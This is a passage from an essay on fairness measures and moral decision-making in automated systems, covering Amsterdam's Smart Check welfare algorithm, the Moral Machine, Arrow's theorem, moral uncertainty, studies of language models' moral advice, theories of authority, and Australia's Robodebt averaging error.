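The city's main measure of fairness was the false positive share, the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in that group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that officials chose it because needless investigations do harm and they wanted to spread that harm evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

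Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the original model and calculated four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that looks worse treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
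| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been flagged (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. But Dutch applicants could also complain, because two in five flags on them were wrong, compared with one in three for non-Dutch applicants.

The base rates follow from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of a group that should not have been flagged, which is 13.70/25.86, or 53 percent, for Dutch applicants and 17.68/43.88, or 40 percent, for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates are therefore about 47 and 60 percent. Subtracting wrong flags from all flags and dividing by the base rate gives true positive rates of about 44 and 59 percent. Putting these into the identity gives:

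Dutch: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26

Non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44

The first term, which depends only on the base rate, and the false positive rate are both about 1.7 times as large for non-Dutch applicants. The other two terms nearly cancel out, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct, but the model also caught a larger share of the non-Dutch applications it was meant to flag.

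These base rates are the shares of applications that the city's own staff judged worth investigating, not rates of fraud, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If staff were more suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, some of the difference between 47 and 60 percent comes from that suspicion. Assuming the labels on Dutch applicants were right, about one in five of the positive labels on non-Dutch applicants would have to be wrong for the true rates to be equal. Biased labels would explain part of the conflict between the measures, and a model that was measured as fair might still treat non-Dutch applicants unfairly.

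The city had a decent moral reason for choosing the false positive share, but spreading wrongful flags evenly across groups can still leave innocent people in one group at greater risk. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15 percent of each group, with the same base rates, a Dutch applicant who should not have been flagged would have faced a 28 percent chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one a 37 percent chance. Equalizing the share might be the right choice for a city worried about its standing with migrants as a group, though an honest applicant has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

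### Reweighting and the pilot

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and it also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The differences by nationality arose even though nationality was not one of the model's 15 features, presumably because some of those features were correlated with it.

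The team then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. Among applications that did not deserve investigation, they did the reverse. This weakened any link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and deserving investigation. To make the model treat nationalities more equally, the team had to use nationality in training, even though the model did not use it to score applicants.

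After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share in testing, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, a comparison the city hadn't made. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that the model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

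The theorems show that the gaps can't all be zero, but a more accurate model could shrink several of them at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole and says that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. In Amsterdam, though, the Dutch already had the worse false discovery rate, so flagging fewer innocent migrants was likely to widen the gap in that rate.

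In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check led to more investigations instead of fewer, and according to Lighthouse Reports it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

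Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population, so the model overestimated the chance that an application deserved investigation. As a rough correction, if half the training cases and 7 percent of real applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean a real chance of about 9 percent. By the cut-off formula, flagging someone at 9 percent makes sense only if missing a bad application is about ten times as bad as investigating a good one. Amsterdam presumably didn't believe that, since it wanted to spare people needless investigations.

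The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women. The rate for women is 22 percent higher, but the difference is only 18 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive. It also says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and that false positives fell, which is hard to reconcile with what Lighthouse Reports found. The city had to run Lighthouse Reports' tests itself, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

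Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The city council agreed the following April. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

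### The caseworkers' own bias

Stopping Smart Check meant going back to caseworkers, who the city knew were also biased. While developing the model, the city had run the same tests on caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before automating a task. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. This bias was roughly the opposite of the first model's and the same as the pilot's.

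Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that stopping it was "a bit like no decision", because it meant returning to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human ones. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. Chen's question is fair, because the caseworkers would have failed that test too. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem suggests that almost any method of picking out applicants will fail it by some measure.

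The comparison doesn't favor the model as clearly as Berkers and Chen imply. The first version was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. In testing, the reweighted version looked fairer than the caseworkers, but the pilot is a better guide to how it would have behaved in use. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city couldn't compare the model with the caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had completely replaced their screening. Officials therefore had to choose between the caseworkers' known bias and the model's bias, which had just changed direction for reasons nobody fully understood.

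Knowing about the caseworkers' bias also gave the city a reason to correct it. Chen said there had been no systematic attempt to do so, and the city repeatedly postponed a report it had promised on human bias in the welfare process. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the City of Amsterdam says that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff can take training on prejudice. The second check applies to the decision about benefits, by which point an applicant may already have gone through a needless investigation.

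### Whether to score applicants at all

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed scoring applicants at all, which the city had taken for granted in its debate about fairness measures. City staff presented the plan to the Council in late 2021 but did not persuade it, even after further meetings. In March 2022, before the city had test results for the first model, the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of welfare applications were fraudulent. It also objected to using age as a sign of risk and to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

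The team changed the model in response to the objections it could meet, dropping age and some other variables. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It could meet the objection to the project itself only by ending the project. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Council, recalled that "everyone was against it".

The 3 percent figure matters because when fraud is rare, even a good tool can flag many honest applicants. Out of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A tool that caught 24 of these and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest would flag 97 honest applicants, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. Making these errors equally common among Dutch and non-Dutch applicants wouldn't reduce the number of errors.

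But a low rate doesn't by itself show that scoring is wrong. Doctors screen for cancers that far fewer than 3 percent of patients have, because missing one is so serious and a second test is usually bearable. Besides fraud, Smart Check looked for honest mistakes that would later leave applicants in debt to the city, so the share of applications worth investigating was probably higher than 3 percent. The Council's argument also depends on the claim that investigations are too harmful, or the errors too minor, to justify processing every applicant's data. Its members were well placed to judge how harmful investigations are.

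De Koning doubted that the Council would ever have approved. He told the reporters that there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system and that its members were afraid of another scandal. His remark doesn't answer their argument, and people can have good reasons to be afraid. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics have found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical of automated benefit decisions.

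Officials had a better reply, that applicants were already under suspicion. Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant's home, and caseworkers were still sending people to investigators. Bodaar said the aim was to check only the people who really needed it. The Algorithm Register entry lists proportionality as one of the model's advantages, because better predictions would mean fewer unnecessary investigations. If the number of investigations will stay about the same, this is a strong argument, and the Council's refusal to engage would have left applicants subject to the caseworkers' bias. Van der Vliet accepted that the existing system discriminated and said the Council had always said so.

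The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to compare the model with. Officials compared it with the caseworkers, while the Council and de Zwart compared it with a less suspicious welfare office. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. That would need similar data and skills but have a different goal, and measuring Smart Check's fairness would not have led anyone to consider it, whichever measure they used. After the project ended, the city moved some way towards the Council's view. In its draft letter, the city says it wants to shift its emphasis from checking whether applications are lawful to treating them as requests for help. A spokesperson added that a city has limited options because national welfare law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

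City councillors had little chance to discuss any of this before the pilot. They heard about Smart Check in March 2023, after several years of work and in the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked. She said that politics or ethics comes in with questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified.

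### Whether discrimination law picks a measure

The law sometimes requires a particular measure of fairness, and if it had done so in Amsterdam, the city wouldn't have had to choose one. Chouldechova notes that laws or regulations may require employers or universities to hire or admit people from different groups in equal proportions, which is a rule about the first row of the Amsterdam table. She finds such a rule hard to justify for predictions of reoffending, and it would be just as hard to justify for welfare checks if one group actually made more mistakes on its forms.

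Lawyers assessing discrimination usually have to answer questions that no measure can settle. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises on equal treatment, asked the computer scientist Hilde Weerts whether fairness measures match the way lawyers assess discrimination. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports that she found similarities but concluded that the measures can't establish or rule out discrimination by themselves. If a hiring algorithm selects more men than women, a measure can show the size of the difference, but not whether there is a good reason for it, which population to compare the results with, or how it affects the women who lose out.

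Three of Amsterdam's measures count the same wrongly flagged people but divide that number by different populations: everyone in the group, everyone in it who was flagged, or everyone in it who should not have been flagged. A lawyer for a non-Dutch applicant would probably choose the last measure, and a lawyer for a Dutch applicant the second. Lighthouse Reports suggests that unequal false discovery rates could breach norms of equal treatment, since a flag would then be wrong more often for one group than for another. That argument is plausible, but so is the complaint of a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong and was about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch applicant in the same position.

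Regulators have mostly told public bodies to look for discrimination without saying how to measure it. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority listed five conditions under which public bodies could use risk profiling without a specific law. In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (2025), Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University, explains that the first two require a public body to investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and to keep checking for it afterwards. As she describes them, neither condition specifies a statistical measure. She argues that the authority's advice also omits requirements in European human rights law.

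If an applicant had taken Amsterdam to court, the city would therefore have had to give its own reasons for the false positive share. A judge who accepted those reasons could still have asked whether the city needed to score applicants at all.

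## Attempts to turn moral judgement into a procedure

Amsterdam's officials had to choose a measure of fairness and defend it with ordinary moral arguments. Some researchers hope that another tool could take over this task. They have tried adding up many people's views of what is right, weighing moral theories by how likely each is to be true, and, most recently, asking an AI model. If any of these methods worked, a further calculation would supply the values that people now choose as inputs.

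### Adding up people's judgements

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories.

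Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Visitors also favored executives over homeless people, though less strongly, and the preference for high-status characters was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries than in a largely Latin American group.

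Awad and colleagues warn that their visitors selected themselves, and that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". The preference for the young also clashes with German guidelines on automated driving, which rule out distinctions by age. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad called the project's original purpose purely descriptive. But he and other members of the team also helped to design a system that would use the answers to make decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built it in four steps:

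1. They collected 18.3 million choices between pairs of outcomes from 1.3 million voters.
2. For each voter i, they estimated a list of weights, βᵢ, on features of an outcome, such as how many children survive. A voter's score for outcome x is βᵢ · x, and the probability that she prefers x to z is Φ(βᵢ · (x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the gap in scores, the surer the choice.
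3. They averaged the weights of all the voters to get a single list, β̄.
4. A car facing a dilemma would pick the outcome with the highest β̄ · x.

The car would do this only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle the matter. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, whereas polling millions of modelled voters would take far too long.

In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged weights picked the same winner as a fuller count of the modelled voters' rankings 98.2 percent of the time with two options, and 95.1 percent with ten. These figures show that averaging rarely changes the winner, but they don't measure how well the models represent the voters, who made only about 14 choices each. In a simulation with invented voters, models based on 30 choices per voter picked the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84.3 percent of the time. No test could establish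 that the winner was morally right. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that nobody has shown a credible decision to be an ethical one.

The system also depends on someone's choice of features. The website recorded sex, fitness and profession but not race, and leaving out race is an ethical choice. If the site had shown race, some visitors would probably have let it affect their answers, and the designers would have had to decide whether to count those answers. They face the same decision about the preference for executives over homeless people. The designers need a moral view that the votes can't provide, whether they delete this preference and overrule the voters or keep it and accept that voters are entitled to rank people this way.

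A defender might reply that individual mistakes cancel out in a large enough crowd, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives this some support. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time when each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, but only about 2 percent of the time when each has a 40 percent chance. Voters who share a prejudice also aren't independent. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer to find, and that a panel of experts could appeal to it just as well as the public.

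The method makes more sense when the voters have some claim to decide the matter. Some of the same researchers adapted it for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to other organisations. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted roughly 90 percent of their choices correctly.

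### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting can also fail when every voter is well informed and sincere. Suppose a hospital committee of three ranks the rules that Dr Goodwill could have used for her last bed:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Most lives | Most years | Coin toss |
| Ben | Most years | Coin toss | Most lives |
| Cal | Coin toss | Most lives | Most years |

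Ana and Cal prefer lives to years, Ana and Ben prefer years to a coin toss, and Ben and Cal prefer a coin toss to lives. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever rule the committee adopts, two members would prefer the same alternative. The chair can exploit this by choosing the order of the votes. If she holds a vote between lives and years and puts the winner against the coin toss, the coin toss wins. If she starts with years against the coin toss and puts the winner against lives, lives wins.

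The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Take any method that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. Arrow's theorem says that no such method can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
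- No member's ranking always decides the group's.

The Borda count, which gives an option points for its place in each ranking, avoids circles by giving up the second condition. Suppose that in a committee of five, three members rank lives first, years second and the coin last, while two rank years first, the coin second and lives last. With two points for a first place and one for a second, years gets 7 points, lives 6 and the coin 2. Removing the coin, which nobody ranked first, changes the winner to lives, by three votes to two.

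Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, and majority voting works well then. Circles also can't arise if everyone's preferences line up along one scale, as they might over a speed limit. The theorem doesn't show that moral questions have no correct answers. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, infers from the theorem that any way of breaking an allocation decision into criteria is a normative choice. That claim is plausible, but the theorem gives it little support because it is about combining rankings.

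Methods that use the strength of people's preferences can also escape the theorem, and Noothigattu and colleagues in effect use one. Their averaged weights give each outcome a single score, so the ranking can't go in a circle. But such methods must compare the strength of different people's preferences. If Ana, Ben and Cal each give two points to their first choice and one to their second, the three rules tie. If Ana's preferences count double because she feels more strongly, lives wins. In Noothigattu and colleagues' model, a voter who answers consistently gets larger weights than one who wavers, and so has more influence on the average. It's hard to see why answering trolley problems consistently should give someone more influence.

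### Kidneys and the missing answer key

Choosing who gets a kidney is closer to a decision that hospitals face. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a study in which Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient. An algorithm used the answers only to break ties between plans that matched the same number of patients with kidneys, so the answers did not affect the main goal of matching as many patients as possible. Even tie-breaking needs care, because people who prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time don't necessarily think the young patient's claim is nine times as strong.

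In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave similar choices to nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared their answers with people's answers in earlier experiments. Where more than 90 percent of people agreed, the models agreed with them. In contested cases, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. People generally put a patient's age ahead of drinking habits, while many models did the opposite. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking habits or health.

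Answers from the same model also varied much less than answers from different people. Across 14 choices, 17.31 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.24 and 6.19 percent of answers from each model. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin toss as a third option, people chose it fairly often and the models hardly ever did. If a hospital asks one model every time, it won't see the minority's answers or any sign that the choice was close, even if a single model arguably has no reason to reproduce a population's disagreements.

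Training models on people's choices improves predictions of their later choices, but only up to a point. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on the first 30 of 40 decisions made by each of 132 people, then tested how well the models predicted the last ten. The best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 percent accuracy, about the same as a simple decision tree. After training on answers that included coin tosses, the models began to choose the coin too, but mostly in the wrong cases, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which a person had chosen it.

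AllotNet is a model meant to help rank households for humanitarian aid. Nowak had no correct answers to test it against, so he invented a population and fixed its preferences in advance. Over 5.6 million simulated sessions, the model recovered those preferences well enough to pass all sixteen of his checks. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model can learn what a population prefers, but it can't show whether those preferences are any good. Nowak hasn't yet trained the model on real people's answers. Under his rule, the software may put people in a queue for human review but may never reject anyone.

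### Calculating with moral doubt

The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord start from one person's uncertainty instead of many people's opinions. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), they propose treating doubt about morality much as people already treat doubt about the weather. You might carry an umbrella when there's a 20 percent chance of rain, because getting soaked is much worse than carrying it. Similarly, someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that eating meat is seriously wrong might give it up, because vegetables are a small sacrifice. The rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. If p₁ is your confidence in the first moral theory and V₁(A) is the value that theory gives to action A, then

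EC(A) = p₁ × V₁(A) + p₂ × V₂(A) + …

and you choose the action with the highest total.

This needs a common unit, which the theories may not have. Suppose Dr Goodwill is 60 percent confident that she should save the most lives and 40 percent confident that she should save the most years of life. On the invented figures for her two patients, giving Webster the bed saves 0.04 expected lives and 0.48 expected years, and giving it to Suarez saves 0.03 lives and 0.72 years. To add these up, Goodwill must decide how many years on the second theory matter as much as one life on the first:

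| Years that count as much as one life | Expected choiceworthiness of choosing Webster | Expected choiceworthiness of choosing Suarez |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.432 | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.468 |
| 30 | 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.912 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.828 |

If Goodwill counts one life as equal to ten years, Suarez gets the bed. The result switches to Webster at sixteen years, so Webster gets the bed at thirty. Going from ten to thirty triples every value in the lives theory, but the theory still ranks Webster higher by the same ratio. Goodwill's confidence hasn't changed either, and she can't get the exchange rate from either theory.

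One remedy is to rescale the theories so that the values each assigns to the options have the same variance. With only two options, this makes the gap between them the same size on every theory. Webster then wins because 60 percent is more than 40. Rescaling removes the arbitrary exchange rate, but it also removes the reason for doing the calculation, which was to let a less likely theory win when the stakes are higher on that theory. For theories that only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another, MacAskill has proposed the Borda count, but adding an irrelevant option can still change the answer.

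Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have suggested a moral parliament. Goodwill would imagine a hundred delegates, 60 for the lives theory and 40 for the years theory, who bargain and then vote. In a vote on a single bed, the larger party could always win, so Bostrom proposed that delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning matched its share of the votes. Over many beds, the years delegates might give way when few years were at stake, in return for getting their way when a young patient stood to gain decades. The idea is attractive because each side reveals what matters most to it without anyone setting an exchange rate. But somebody has to write the parliament's rules, including its agenda and its limits on threats. And if three theories with equal numbers of delegates ranked the triage rules as Ana, Ben and Cal did, a simple majority vote would produce the same cycle.

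The starting probabilities are also a value input, and nobody can check them against a record of outcomes as one can with rain forecasts. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts who are morally uncertain could use expected choiceworthiness to justify the rules they build into AI systems. They add that this justification is only as strong as the case for the decision rule, and that a critic may call it the wrong kind of justification. The method seems useful for a person deciding how to live, since it prompts her to consider what would follow if she were wrong. But a hospital using it would have to explain to Suarez why Goodwill's 60 percent should count rather than his own estimate.

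### Asking an AI model

Early attempts to automate moral advice copied the judgements of particular people. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) describes MedEthEx, a program that learned from one medical ethicist. The ethicist rated how strongly each of four duties bore on a case and said which response was right, and the program looked for a rule that fitted all her answers. Because it needed one answer for each case, it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

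Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, was trained on about 1.7 million judgements by ordinary people. It classed killing a bear as wrong but killing one to save your child as acceptable. Users soon found that it also classed terrible acts as acceptable if they added that everybody would be happy. Its makers had used the public's judgements because they thought imposing values through such a system was "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone" (quoted in Steingrüber and Baum). But they still decided which judgements to collect and how to turn them into answers.

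General-purpose chatbots have since done much better, at least according to people who read their advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies of OpenAI's models that Danica Dillion and colleagues published in 2025. In the first, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly higher than other people's. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist column in the New York Times. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American quotes the team's conclusion that such models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", but also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who advises treating such results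 skeptically.

GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training, which is one reason for caution. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the Times published after the release of the older GPT-4. The researchers also showed GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing, so that style wouldn't determine which advice people preferred. People who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4's advice in 57 percent of choices. The figure was 59.6 percent for laypeople and 55.5 percent for a panel of academics and clergy, but only 11 panel members took part in this comparison, and their result was compatible with no preference.

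In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to the model's writing style.

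Meincke and colleagues then asked 642 people whether they wanted advice from a human expert or an AI. Before seeing any advice, people chose the human expert 72.6 percent of the time. This fell to 53.2 percent among those who saw both answers with their sources labelled, and to 46.3 percent among those who saw them without labels. Much of the resistance to AI moral advice may therefore come from never having read any. But people were judging which advice was more useful, and they can find advice useful even when it is wrong.

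Comparisons of models with public opinion give more mixed results. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues had GPT-4o and an older model predict how 940 people would rate 60 actions. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the predictions correlated highly with the real ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 cases. These differences are errors of prediction, but a model that disagrees with the public isn't necessarily wrong about morality. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate models' ethical competence, and found that they mostly check whether models match human judgements on carefully selected cases, a standard by which a model in a slave-owning society would have scored well for approving of slavery.

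Consistency is easier to test, since an adviser who gives opposite answers to the same question must be wrong at least once. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, from 2023, found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it, and that its advice swayed readers either way. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, from December 2025, reports that the advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning readier to harm a few people for the greater good of many. A software update could therefore change the ethics of a hospital that relied on such a model, without any discussion among its staff.

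Small changes to a prompt can also substantially alter models' answers, even in models trained to imitate human judgement, according to work by Schröder and colleagues that Dickerson and colleagues cite. In Dickerson and colleagues' own kidney study, two models became more or less willing to abstain depending on how the option was phrased. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and the newer ones may well be more consistent. People are inconsistent too, so a fair test would compare people and models on the same rewordings.

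### Whether reliability would bring authority

Even critics of AI advisers should take seriously the possibility that one will become more reliable than most people. It doesn't get tired, it can recall far more cases than any ethics committee, and it has no personal interest in the decision, such as a relative who needs the hospital bed. In *Meet your new medical ethicist*, the medical ethicist and barrister Sokol (2025) already considers ChatGPT a credible adviser for doctors, always available and infinitely patient, though he advises a second opinion from a human on important matters.

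It is hard to tell when a tool can make sound moral judgements. Reviewers can check its facts, its consistency and its answers to easy cases. They can also check whether it raises considerations that people accept on reflection, which is roughly how they judge human ethicists. But the kidney study suggests that performance on easy cases is a poor guide to performance on hard ones. The models agreed with people where nearly everybody agreed, but differed from them where people were divided and a hospital might want advice.

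If a tool did prove more reliable, Joseph Raz's service conception of authority would seem to favor it. On this view, authority depends on whether people would act better on their own reasons by following directives. Raz adds that people should let such a directive replace their own weighing of those reasons, not treat it as another reason to weigh. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, for instance, miss the point if they treat her ruling as one more opinion. A junior doctor who reliably does better by following a triage tool would then have reason to follow it even when a case looks different to him. But this authority depends on the person and the question, so the same tool might have none over a senior colleague who does better without it, or on questions where its record is poor.

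David Estlund would accept that the tool gives better answers but deny that this gives it authority over anyone. He also objects to rule by the well educated because they may share biases that nobody has yet identified and that outweigh the benefits of their education. The same objection applies to a model trained on text that comes much more from some groups than from others. A long public record would weaken this objection, because hidden biases tend to show up eventually.

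Estlund's main objection still applies to a triage tool with a good record, at least where people disagree about the standard. To show that the tool passes Raz's test, someone has to judge whether its past decisions were right. If it always gives the bed to the patient who would otherwise lose the most years of life, its record is perfect to someone who wants to save the most years but poor to someone who wants to save the most lives. The record can't show which of them should judge it. Where everyone already shares a standard, as with avoiding a fatal dose of a drug, Raz's argument is much stronger, and a doctor who ignored a well-tested tool would need a good excuse.

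A tool can also constrain people without authority over them. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that won't buy meat. It issues no command, and the user isn't coerced if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself. If that assistant became the only practical way to shop, its designers would be coercing her and would owe her a justification. Patients in intensive care similarly can't choose a different triage system.

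## What law adds to a decision tool

People who can't opt out of a decision tool, such as hospital patients and welfare applicants, need some other protection against bad treatment. Law usually provides it, and much of what law provides would be necessary even if the tool never made a mistake.

Consider a council camera that reads number plates and fines drivers who overstay in a car park. The camera can identify a car and measure how long it stayed. A driver who receives a fine also relies on six things that the camera can't supply:

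- A legal basis. The council may fine her only because a statute gives it that power, and only up to the amount the statute allows.
- Public rules known in advance. A sign at the entrance gave the time limit before she parked.
- Reasons. The notice gives the time, the place and the rule she broke.
- Contestation, meaning the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. She can send the council a photograph of her permit.
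- An independent judge. If the council rejects the photograph, somebody who doesn't work for the council can look at it.
- A remedy. If she wins, she gets her money back.

A better camera would mean fewer appeals, but one that never misread a plate would still need a statute behind its fines.

Lawyers discuss most of this list under the heading of the rule of law. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas separates "thick" accounts of that idea, which include values such as democracy and human rights, from "thin" ones, which cover only form and procedure. He prefers a thin account, partly because justice and legitimacy already have their own names. His list of requirements comes from the legal theorist Lon Fuller. Rules must be general, published, forward-looking, clear, consistent with each other, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must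 act in accordance with them, which Fuller called congruence. A state could meet all eight requirements and still have cruel laws. Congruence matters most for decision tools, because people can plan their lives around the law only if officials apply it as published.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed the test of congruence on a national scale. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpayments from welfare recipients, going back to the financial year 2010–11. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The department compared the incomes people had reported with tax office data (The New Daily, 2023). Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the department used yearly income divided by 26.

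Take a shop assistant who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the other 13, when she earns nothing. Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, and A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000. Averaging therefore assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no income at all. To see how this becomes a debt, assume a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200:

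| Method | Income per fortnight on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$600 | A$7,800 |
| Averaging | A$1,000 | A$600 − 0.5 × A$800 = A$200 | A$2,600 |

She received A$7,800, so averaging shows an overpayment of A$5,200. In fact she owes nothing.

The program's arithmetic was correct. The mistake was to treat a yearly average as evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The two figures agree for a person on the same wage all year, but a researcher who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry points out in The Conversation that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and that students' earnings are especially uneven because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

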